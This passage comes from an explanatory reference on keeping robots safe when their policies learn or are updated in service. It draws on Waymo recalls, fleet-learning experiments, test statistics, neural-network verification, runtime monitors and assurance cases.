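They also switched the teacher off in the 1st and 20th episodes to test the learner alone. By the 20th, after 300 seconds of practice, the learner could walk safely by itself. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) describes a similar check on an earlier system. These checks are useful but brief, since an episode in the 2025 work lasts 15 seconds. Engineers could get better evidence from a robot in service by counting interventions after every policy update, and they could withdraw any update that made interventions more frequent.

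### Interventions that nobody needed

People may switch off a filter that interferes too often. One pilot told researchers studying the F-16 system that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The system's designers therefore ranked doing no harm as their first requirement, not interfering second and preventing collisions third.

To decide when the system should act, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. Robot designers could run a similar study with hospital staff and a delivery robot. But intervening later leaves less room for model errors, so a filter that rarely annoys people needs a more accurate model. Hobbs and colleagues contrast aircraft with lifts, where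 reopening the doors unnecessarily does little harm and failing to detect a person in the doorway is much worse.

### People and hazards missing from the formula

The barrier function uses the robot's estimate of the distance to a person, so the errors described in the section on perception affect it too. A wider margin can compensate for an error in that estimate, but it doesn't help if the detector misses the person.

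*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control. It recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor, because copies of one system can share a design fault. For example, a delivery robot could use a laser scanner that stops it for any nearby object in its path, whether or not the neural network recognises a person.

The filter also needs a safe response when its own sensors fail. The F-16 system disables its automatic recovery if a supporting system fails, because a faulty navigation unit could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. This works because a pilot can normally take over. A robot without an operator should slow down or stop instead, if it can do so safely.

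Some hazards can't be expressed as measurements in a safety filter's formula. A filter for distances and speeds would not have stopped the car in the 2020 roadmap from running its engine in a closed garage, or the kitchen robot from putting a hot pan on a plastic chair. Hobbs and colleagues accept that engineers can rarely write every constraint as a single set of equations. The F-16's designers had to identify such cases individually and add separate rules, such as one that blocks automatic recovery during aerial refuelling.

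Rules that list what is allowed can cover more situations than rules that list what is forbidden. If a kitchen robot may put hot objects only on the hob or a metal rack, the rule protects a plastic chair even though nobody thought of chairs. The robot will sometimes refuse a safe surface, and a person will have to approve it. The rule also works only if the robot can tell that an object is hot.

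## How do robots in use today learn and get updated?

Safety filters are most useful when a robot's policy changes as it works, but few commercial robots seem to learn that way. Where details are public, the company usually trains a new version on its own computers, checks it and sends it to the robots. The policy then does not change until the next update. The evidence is good for robotaxis but thin for most other robots. Some developers train a shared policy while their robots work, but the published cases are mainly experiments.

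### Robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, has left a detailed public record because US vehicle makers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). When NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, the company's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were driving about two million more each week. A later filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 cars.

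Waymo's cars run software releases identified by date. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a defect that appeared with its release of 20 August 2025, and uses its records of the software on each car to identify the affected cars. Waymo also mentions a normal release schedule and the option of sending urgent fixes outside it. This is consistent with driving policies that stay frozen between releases, although it doesn't rule out smaller changes on individual cars. Maps can change without a new driving policy. In spring 2026, according to NHTSA, Waymo updated its cars' maps and tightened its weather limits while it was still developing a software remedy for another defect.

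Waymo approves its own releases. Its Field Safety Committee decides on urgent fixes and limits on where the cars may drive, and its Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall. Regulators can investigate afterwards, but in the August 2025 case Waymo had finished installing the fix more than three weeks before it filed the recall report.

When a self-driving car's software cannot identify something with confidence, it can send a query to a remote worker, who replies with information or advice. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car in Texas that sent a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered it.

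### Arms, legged robots and humanoids

Robot arms can learn from experience even if their policy is frozen while they work. *$\pi_{0.6}^*$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains a vision-language-action model for two-armed robots. The researchers collect a batch of attempts, retrain the model and put the new version on the robots. They say they chose batches for convenience, and they call continuous updating a promising direction for future work. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging.

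The 16 robots that Wang and colleagues ran at the Chinese company AGIBOT are an exception, since their policy kept changing while they worked. During this live training, the researchers updated only the part of the network that generates movements and froze the larger part that interprets images and instructions. This reduced the computation needed for updates and preserved what the model had already learned about objects and words.

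Legged inspection robots also depend on learned control. In *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*, Fiorillo (2026), the chief legal officer of Boston Dynamics, told a US House subcommittee that the company's robots work in semiconductor plants, energy plants and police departments. He said that machine learning and reinforcement learning increasingly create the software that controls their motion, and that robots now learn tasks by observing people or other robots. These statements describe how the company makes its software, but not whether a robot's policy changes at a customer's site.

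The same uncertainty applies to humanoids, which Fiorillo argues suit factories because they fit into workspaces built for people. Little is public about who approves a humanoid's software or how its maker withdraws a bad version. Makers of warehouse arms, legged robots and humanoids don't file the recall reports required of road vehicle makers. It is plausible that most of these robots run frozen policies, but public documents don't establish it.

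### A fleet update, step by step

Suppose a company has 1,000 delivery trolleys in hospitals, and some brake too late when people come out of doorways. To fix this with a fleet update, engineers first need data. Each trolley records what it sensed and did, along with its software version, since a fault may affect only some versions. In the 96-robot experiment in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and the software then sent it to the training computers as a single record.

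Most records show routine work, so the next step is to find the useful ones. Marking an attempt as a failure doesn't show when it went wrong, so the software in *Learning from Fleet Experience* takes up to three seconds of each failed attempt, ending a third of a second before the recording stops. It then searches successful attempts for stretches with similar camera images and joint positions, typically keeps the ten closest, and trains the robots on those more often. The robots therefore imitate only successes. This can't help much if no robot has ever succeeded from a similar position. The trolley company would also have to flag hard braking, because otherwise a delivery in which a trolley nearly hit someone would still count as a success.

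Engineers then retrain the policy. Amin and colleagues start every round from the same pretrained model instead of the latest version, which they found helped avoid drift over several rounds. The next version therefore doesn't inherit the parameters from a bad round, though data from that round can still affect later ones.

Testing can begin in simulation. Engineers might replay a recorded near miss, then make the person appear slightly later, walk faster or push a bed. They can run thousands of these variations overnight, and rerun old tests to check that the trolley hasn't lost an ability. But simulated people may not react as patients do, and the tests contain only hazards that somebody thought to include.

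The new version can then run on a working trolley without controlling it, which is often called shadow mode. It receives live sensor data and computes its own commands, but the old version drives. If the old version brakes for a nurse and the new one would have continued, the software records the disagreement for an engineer to examine. Shadow mode works well for testing a single decision, but engineers can learn little from it about a sequence of decisions, because the trolley never goes where the new version would have taken it and the nurse never reacts to the new version's driving.

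After these checks, the company might release the version to ten trolleys, then 100, then all of them. At each stage, engineers compare the new version with the old one on collisions, hard braking, stops and requests for help. If the new version does worse, they roll back to a stored copy of the old one, which must still work with the current maps and hardware. Rolling back is easier in a fleet that shares one policy than in a fleet of 1,000 robots that have each learned something different.

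### An update that introduced a fault

Waymo's school-bus recall shows several of these steps. Its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August 2025 software release, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA, some cars that had stopped for a school bus then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, because their software determined that they were blocking the bus.

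The fault came from an interaction between the new prediction method and an older feature. A test of the predictor alone could have shown better predictions without revealing the fault. For this reason, the 2024 US roadmap recommends that engineers judge learned components by their effect on the whole robot.

Waymo's field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then passed it. In October, its engineers noticed such events becoming more common, found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to release the fix ahead of the normal schedule. After validating it, Waymo installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided to conduct a recall. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

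A fleet update reached every car within eight weeks of the first known event. The same process had spread the fault through the fleet, and a staged release probably would not have caught it. The fleet received the 12 citations within about seven weeks, while driving roughly 14 million miles, or about 1.2 million miles per citation. If Waymo had first tried the August release on 5% of its cars, they would have driven about 100,000 miles a week and received about one citation every 12 weeks. Citations undercount the events, since the first known case didn't lead to one, but staged releases are still better at catching common faults than rare ones. A planned test with a real school bus could have been more informative than many miles of ordinary driving.

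In December 2025, after the update, Waymo tested how its software handled school buses in Austin, Texas. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported in January 2026 that the city's school district had counted 24 violations, some of them after the update and the recall.

In one of the later cases, a remote worker made the error. On 12 January 2026, according to the NTSB, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It asked the worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the worker replied, and six passed it in total, including the Waymo car. There was no crash. The robots described earlier that ask for help when they are uncertain also depend on people answering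 correctly. Retraining the driving policy would not prevent such an error unless the car also learned when not to rely on an answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix had worked, because "a majority of incidents occurred" after the date of the fix (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

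That majority shows that the update did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished installing the fix, and almost a year had passed since then. Most of the violations could therefore have happened after the fix even if they had become much less frequent. Investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period, and which violations had the original cause.

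### Limiting the robots until a fix is ready

Rolling back to an older release would have been an option for the school-bus fault, because the older releases didn't have it. Rolling back doesn't help when every earlier version has the same weakness. Waymo's construction-zone recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the company changed where and under what conditions its cars may drive.

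In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. The Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until measures were in place to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Some had failed to recognise the zone or had prioritised avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. According to NHTSA, Waymo installed new software between 16 and 29 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone.

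Waymo took a similar approach to flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo had applied tighter weather limits and new maps to all the affected cars by 20 April 2026, before it had a permanent remedy. Such restrictions reduce service, but engineers can apply them quickly and predict their effects more easily than those of a retrained policy.

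The June update did not fix the freeway problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways over a series of construction-zone incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the US and announced another recall because its cars might enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, but it had no remedy ready. A separate recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car stopped obeying a police officer's hand signals when something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished installing the update for that fault on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

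### Learning from practice on real robots

Research on robot arms shows what fleets could gain from learning more continuously. With HIL-SERL, a 2024 method, an arm learned a precise skill on real hardware from a few demonstrations, trial and error, and a person's corrections. Wang and colleagues say that such methods can teach difficult skills quickly, but that each policy learns one task from scratch. More recent work starts from a large model that can already do many tasks and uses practice to make it more reliable.

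Amin and colleagues train a second network to estimate how many steps a robot still needs to finish its task. Each step earns a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. The software then judges a short run of N actions by its advantage:

A = r(k) + … + r(k+N−1) + V(k+N) − V(k),

where r is the reward and V is minus the expected number of remaining steps. Suppose the network expects a robot folding a shirt to need 100 more steps, and ten steps later expects it to need only 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100, or 10, because the robot has saved ten steps. If the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, the software labels the action as positive. The policy learns from good and bad actions alike, each with its label, and in use the software asks it for positive ones.

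The researchers label every human correction as positive because they assume experts correct robots well. They also warn that a person taking over disrupts the robot's work and that the quality of experts' corrections varies. They rely on corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and on the robot's own practice to improve finer points such as speed.

After practice, the policies succeeded in over 90% of attempts at every main task except folding varied laundry. For that task and for making espresso, successes per hour more than doubled and failures fell by about half. In a separate test, the researchers laid out a T-shirt so that the starting policy often folded it incorrectly, with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts without any human corrections, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time.

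Box assembly shows why each version needs checking. Each round used 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an expert could take over. After the first round, the robots succeeded more often but completed fewer boxes per hour. After the second, they completed about twice as many boxes per hour as they had originally. A company that measured only the success rate would have released the first version without noticing that it was slower.

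Wang and colleagues trained one policy for eight tasks in four hours, using about 60 robot-hours of practice. Its average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy that only imitated demonstrations. Training on stored data alone reached 0.88, so learning during use added 0.07 of the 0.19 gain. It helped most with long tasks such as making tea and packing shoes, where the average rose from 0.79 to 0.91. In long tasks, a step that took one retry earned half a point, so the score is not purely a success rate. A version of Amin and colleagues' method scored 0.85 in the same comparison, though Wang and colleagues had adapted it to train a single policy for all eight tasks.

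*Learning from Fleet Experience* has the highest success rates and the largest fleet of the three. Experts first trained the policy with demonstrations and corrections, then stopped supplying actions. In the phone-packaging task, learning across 96 robots cut failures from 25 in 120 trials to 2. The policy ran on remote computers, which sent the robots actions on request. A local fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot. The software restarted failed robot processes while the other robots kept working, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of total robot time to faults.

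| Source | Task | Practice | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | Assembling boxes | Two rounds of 960 attempts | Judged outcomes, reset the scene and corrected some attempts | About 90% success at folding and at labelling within ten minutes |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight tasks, including restocking and making drinks | 16 robots, about 60 robot-hours | Took over when they judged it necessary | Average score of 0.95, up from 0.76 with imitation alone |
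| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Packaging phones | 96 robots | Judged outcomes and reset the scene | 98.3% success, up from 79.2% |

These results measure how well the robots did their tasks, not how safe they were. The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* maximises the average of a score that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Amin and colleagues also reward speed, and they count spilling the coffee or dropping part of the espresso machine as a failure, regardless of how much harm it does. Wang and colleagues state that their method "does not explicitly model execution safety". To learn whether practice makes a robot safer, researchers would have to record things like peak contact forces, emergency stops and near misses for each version of the policy.

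### Has learning in service injured anyone?

Investigators appear not to have traced any publicly documented injury or near miss to a robot changing its own policy in service. This is only weak evidence of safety, because few robots learn that way and operators were present during the published experiments. Accident reports outside road traffic may also not record which policy version was running.

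The school-bus fault is the closest known case. Austin's school district documented a Waymo car that stopped briefly for a school bus and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to The Straits Times. Waymo didn't explain in its recall filing whether the new prediction method had learned from the fleet's own driving. If it had, the fault came from deployment-time learning as defined here, through a fleet update; otherwise, it was an ordinary software fault.

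A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA set out to examine whether the car had been cautious enough given the school drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limit. The agency did not attribute the collision to an update or to learning.

Investigators could link the school-bus fault to an update only because the cars ran releases with known dates and Waymo knew which release each car had. If every car had retrained itself overnight, the company would have needed to store each car's nightly version, and the data used to train it, to find out when the behaviour began.

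## Why is a learning robot hard to verify, and what evidence can be given?

Records of which software each robot ran help investigators after an accident. They also matter beforehand, because tests and proofs of safety apply to a particular version. This evidence must cover both verification, which is checking that a robot meets its specification (the written statement of what it must do), and validation, which is checking that the specification is right for the place and people it is meant for.

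Suppose a hospital trolley's specification requires it to stay half a metre from every person, and verification shows that it always does. A patient walks past with a drip stand and a tube trailing to one side. The trolley stays half a metre from the patient's body but catches the tube. Verification could not have revealed this mistake, because the trolley did what the specification required, but somebody who had watched patients walk with drips might have found it.

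Learning can undo both kinds of work. A new policy may no longer keep the half metre, so engineers have to verify it again. If the trolley learns a quicker route through the children's ward, it may still meet every written requirement, but those requirements did not take toddlers into account.

### Four obstacles

Nobody can write a complete specification for an open environment. A lift has a fixed number of doors, floors and buttons, so its designers can list most of what may happen, but a hospital corridor may contain wet floors, dropped crutches and running visitors. In their research agenda for self-adaptive robots, Sartaj and colleagues write that a robot's requirements may also have to change while it works, and that current methods struggle to allow this while keeping safety guarantees intact. As a partial remedy, they describe SLEEC, a language for writing social, legal and ethical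 rules with exceptions and time limits. Such a rule might make the trolley wait at doorways unless it carries urgent medicine, in which case it must sound a warning within two seconds.

Neural networks are also too large to examine exhaustively. Many consist of units that are either off and output zero, or on and output a weighted sum of their inputs. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, and each pattern has its own formula from input to output. There are also too many possible inputs to check one by one. *ROVER* (2025) verifies a policy for a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot. The policy picks one of five turning speeds based on 24 laser distances, the robot's heading and its distance to the goal. Even if each laser distance could take only ten values, there would be 10^24 combinations.

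Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose every trolley in a hospital stops when it meets another. Each trolley behaves safely, but two that meet in front of a fire exit will block it. Waymo's school-bus fault arose in a similar way, when a new prediction method interacted badly with an older feature.

Finally, evidence applies only to the combination of policy, robot and surroundings that engineers tested, so it no longer holds when the robot changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues that a safety claim should name the permitted tools, loads, objects, kinds of contact, supervision and distance from people, because a label such as "indoor operation" is too vague. It also proposes that software check the robot's identity, configuration and condition before allowing it to start a task. For a learning robot, the configuration would have to include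 the exact versions of the policy and any stored memory that affects it.

### How many tests are enough?

The simplest evidence is a long run of tests without a failure. If a robot fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

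(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, or 500 hours at one minute each. If every weekly update resets the count, three robots testing around the clock need almost all of the week's 168 hours to test each version.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Hours at one minute each | Robots testing day and night to finish in a week |
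|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 50,000 | 298 |

A limit of one failure in 10,000 trips is not very strict. If 1,000 trolleys each make 100 trips a day, it allows ten failures a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what counts as a failure, since ten late deliveries are a nuisance but ten collisions with patients would end the programme.

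The calculation also assumes that the test produces no failures. With one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so engineers need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. A version whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 1 in 20 chance of passing the original test. A company that tested one such version every week would release two or three a year by luck.

Running many trials is easier than making them independent. Thirty thousand trips down one empty corridor provide almost no evidence about a crowded one, and any hazard that affects one of those trips probably affects many. The trials have to sample the situations the robot will meet in service, in roughly the same proportions.

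If a robot changes after every trip, no single version completes 30,000 trials. Engineers could instead test the learning process by starting every robot from the same point and counting its first month of learning as one trial. Showing that fewer than 1 in 100 robots learn something dangerous in that month would take 300 robot-months, or 25 robots for a year. For 1 in 10,000, it would take 2,500 robot-years. Either result would apply only while the robots keep learning by the same method in similar places.

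### When earlier evidence still counts

After an update, engineers can reuse earlier evidence about an unchanged part if they can show that the assumptions behind it still hold. For example, if an update alters only the trolley's route planner, a brake test remains valid as long as the new routes don't involve steeper ramps or heavier loads than the test covered.

Engineers can also compare the new policy with the old one directly. Suppose the old policy completed 30,000 trips without a failure and the robots recorded all their sensor data. They replay those recordings through the new policy. If it issues the same commands at every step of a trip, it would have driven that trip the same way, so the trip also counts as a success for the new policy. If the commands differ on 300 trips, only those are in doubt, and recreating them takes five hours instead of the 500 needed for all 30,000.

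This works well for an update that changes one rule or one part of a map. Retraining a whole network usually changes every command slightly, so no trip matches exactly. Engineers then need a separate argument that small differences in the commands cause only small differences in the motion, which is plausible for a trolley on a flat floor but not for a gripper about to lose hold of a glass.

When a policy chooses its actions partly at random, statisticians can reweight old records instead. They multiply each recorded outcome by

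π_new(u|x) / π_old(u|x),

which is how much more likely the new policy is than the old one to choose action u in state x. Suppose the old policy braked late on 1% of approaches to a doorway and the new one does so on 50%. Each recorded late braking then counts 50 times. A thousand records contain about ten of them. If one of those ten ended in a collision, it adds five percentage points to the estimated collision rate, and if none did, late braking adds nothing. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a single event.

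Longer tasks make this worse, because the ratios multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten decisions, the weight reaches 1,024. Weighting also cannot provide evidence about an action that the old policy never took. The method is useful for rejecting bad versions before a physical test, because it exposes nobody to the new policy.

Engineers might also give less weight to trials run before an update, for example by counting each as half a trial. But to choose the weight, they have to judge how much the update matters, which is what the tests were meant to find out.

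### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification replaces single tests with a mathematical proof that covers a whole range of inputs. A very small network shows how it works. It has one input x, two units and one output:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Suppose y is a braking command, and engineers want to prove that it never falls below zero for any x from 0 to 2. Over that range, the first term lies between 0 and 2 and the subtracted term between 0 and 1. The simplest calculation therefore puts y between −1 and 2, which does not rule out a negative command. The tool then splits the range in two. For x from 0 to 1, the subtracted term is always zero, so y is at least zero. For x from 1 to 2, the first term is at least 1 and the subtracted term is at most 1, so y is again at least zero. Together, the two calculations prove the result for all of the infinitely many values of x from 0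 to 2.

Real tools use tighter bounds than these and split many more times. An annual competition compares them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. Under the 2026 rules, each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, because a false proof of safety is worse than no proof. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds of this kind with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

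The networks vary widely in size. One set of problems uses ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 on-off units. Another uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The properties checked on larger networks cover less. For ACAS Xu, a property can cover a whole region of aircraft positions and speeds, while for an image classifier it typically covers small changes to one picture. That picture will not be among the 36,000 that a trolley's camera takes in an hour at ten pictures a second.

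These tools cannot check the most important requirement for a trolley, that it never miss a person, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values amount to a person. Formal verification is therefore more useful for controllers, whose inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, than for systems that interpret camera images.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two processors that add the same numbers in a different order may get slightly different results. Earlier editions of the competition tolerated small violations, so a proof that a property held and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required each counterexample to meet the input conditions exactly, and ran it on one specified version of the software. They gave a counterexample full points if its output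 came within 0.0001 of violating the property, but did not treat it as refuting another tool's proof. They acknowledge that the result in borderline cases can still depend on how the computation is carried out. A robot's designers can avoid most of these problems by proving a stricter property than they need, such as a clearance of 0.51 metres when the required minimum is 0.5.

Retraining changes the network's parameters, so the old proof no longer applies. Verifying the network again takes less time than driving for 500 hours. The competition allows six hours of computing for each set of problems, which could cover 100 properties at 3.6 minutes each. An engineer could rerun such a set after a nightly update, but if the tool runs out of time before reaching an answer, the new version has no proof.

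### Simulation and the search for failures

In simulation, engineers can test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. According to Sartaj and colleagues, engineers usually begin with a model of the control logic, then run the real software in a simulated world, then connect real sensors and motors, and finally test the complete robot in a controlled place. Moving a test from one stage to the next is difficult because each stage makes different assumptions about sensors and timing.

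Random simulation rarely finds unusual failures. Suppose the trolley fails only when it is turning with a heavy load and somebody steps out within a particular tenth of a second. Random simulation might produce that combination once in 50,000 runs. A targeted search starts from a near miss, changes one thing at a time and keeps each change that brings the trolley closer to a collision, so it may find the failure within a few hundred runs.

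The same idea can test whether a robot adapts when it should. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) changes the points on an autonomous ship's route to create situations that should trigger an adaptation. Engineers can then see whether the ship's software selects a suitable adaptation and checks it properly. Sartaj and colleagues found few studies that test adaptive behaviour.

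A search can find failures but does not measure how common they are. If it produces 20 collisions in 400 scenarios, that does not mean the trolley's collision rate in service is 5%, because the search favours scenarios likely to cause collisions. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the robot may be safe or the search may be poor.

Mutation analysis helps to show how good a set of tests is. Engineers plant deliberate faults in the software and count how many the tests detect. If the tests miss 40 of 100 planted faults, they probably miss real ones too. *UAMTERS* (2026) adapts this method to robot software that contains neural networks, whose behaviour is uncertain even without a planted fault. It argues that most research has concentrated on generating more tests rather than on judging their quality. Weak tests are dangerous in a robot that checks its own changes,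 because they will let bad changes through.

### Monitoring the robot's assumptions

Tests before release can't cover every later change in the robot or its surroundings, so engineers add a runtime monitor, which may simply compare commands with results. *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (2024) gives the example of a robot stuck in mud or sand, whose speed falls far below the expected speed while its battery drains.

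*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor meant to warn of problems before they occur. A digital twin, a software model that follows the real robot, learns from normal operation to forecast the robot's next movements. It also learns to reproduce its own forecasts. When it reproduces a forecast badly, the coming movement is probably unlike anything in its training data. The software repeats each forecast with random parts of the network switched off, and measures uncertainty by how much the results differ. It might raise an alarm when the reproduction error is three standard deviations above the normal average. An alarm with low uncertainty can trigger an adaptation at once, while one with high uncertainty can go to a person.

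Isaku and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated ferry and an indoor mobile robot. For the ferry, the twin forecast five measures of motion in wind, waves and currents. For the robot, it forecast position while the researchers added noise to the robot's motion readings. Given one normal and one abnormal stretch picked at random, the best versions of the monitor would score the abnormal one higher about 98% of the time for the ferry and 96% for the robot. However, the monitor rated every forecast for the robot as confident, which the researchers regard as possible overconfidence.

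A monitor that scores well in such tests can still raise many false alarms in service. Suppose it detects 95% of abnormal stretches and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. If one stretch in 1,000 is abnormal, about 98% of its alarms will be false. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold, but then the monitor will miss more real problems. A monitor that learned what was normal under the old policy may also flag normal behavior under an updated one, so it needs retesting after an update too.

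### Assurance cases

No single method covers everything, so engineers combine methods in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The top claim might be that the trolley is safe enough to deliver meals in the east wing during the day. Narrower claims that the trolley detects people, keeps its distance and stops in time support the top claim, and tests, proofs and records support the narrower ones. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation.

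The diagram helps with a robot that changes mainly because it records what depends on what. If engineers replace the detector, they can follow the links upwards and see that the claims about detecting people and keeping a distance are no longer supported, while the brake tests are still valid. They can then justify retesting only the affected parts, as long as the diagram includes every dependency. If nobody recorded that the braking distance assumes a certain load, the diagram will not show that a policy of carrying two crates makes that distance unreliable.

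Software can also use the argument while the robot runs. Sartaj and colleagues describe AC-ROS, which connects an assurance case to test results and live data and uses the case to choose adaptations that keep the robot within its requirements.

Some of the evidence can come from mathematical models of the robot's software. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses such models for a maintenance robot that photographs the screws in laptops. The controller that adapts the robot's behaviour has six communicating parts, and the paper sets four requirements for two of them. The part that stores information must always supply an image on request. The part that makes plans must be able to reach its planning step, and must never get stuck waiting or loop internally without end.

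Such evidence is exact but covers only specific properties. It can rule out a planner that freezes halfway through an adaptation, but it can't show that the resulting plan is safe for a laptop with a damaged battery. An assurance case has the same weakness on a larger scale, because a clear argument with solid evidence can still miss a hazard that nobody thought of.

### Deciding in advance which changes to allow

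The methods so far require engineers to examine each new version. Engineers can instead verify the process that produces the versions, so that any change it allows is already known to be safe. One way is to define all permitted changes before the robot enters service.

Verifying every configuration a robot can adopt is straightforward if there are finitely many. Passler (2025) models an underwater robot that searches for a pipeline on the seabed and follows it, reconfiguring itself as conditions change. Each valid configuration has its own model, and the tool ProFeat analyses all these models in a single run. The robot can then switch between configurations without further proof, as long as sea conditions match the model's assumptions. But each on/off feature doubles the number of possible combinations, so 20 features give about a million.

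Engineers can also permit a continuous range. In the two-unit braking network, both terms have a weight of 1. Suppose retraining may change each weight by at most 10%. In the worst case the command becomes

y = 0.9 max(0, x) − 1.1 max(0, x − 1),

which is still never below zero for x from 0 to 2. One proof covers every permitted version, and the software only has to reject updates that leave the range. If it allowed changes of 40%, the command could fall to −0.2 at x = 2, so the proof would fail.

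These effects compound in a deep network. If each of ten layers can make its output 10% larger, the final output can be 2.6 times as large. The permitted range for each weight must then be very small, perhaps too small for the robot to learn anything useful. The approach therefore works better for a few physical quantities, such as an estimated mass, or for a small correction to a frozen policy, than for a large network that keeps training.

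### Checking each change before it takes effect

The alternative is to let the robot propose any change and check each one before use. RoboSAPIENS, a European Union research project, is developing this approach. The project runs from January 2024 to December 2026, according to NTNU Intelligent Systems Lab's *EU RIA*. It uses the monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop described at the start of this reference, with the Legitimate step before execution. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026), the project works with four robots, including mobile robots that operate as a fleet.

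The most complete published case is a single TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a laser scanner. In *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software*, Baxter, van Acker and colleagues consider what happens when debris blocks part of the scanner's view. The software averages recent scans to estimate which directions the robot can no longer see. It then plans the shortest series of turns that would bring the hidden areas into view, and checks the plan. If the plan fails the check, the robot uses a default plan already known to be safe.

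Baxter and colleagues set two rules for the checking step. It can't be a neural network, because neural networks can't always be guaranteed to meet safety requirements. Nothing may adapt the checker, although another adaptive process may change the planner. The logic is the same as for a fixed safety filter, but the filter checks individual actions, while the Legitimate step checks changes to the software that chooses them.

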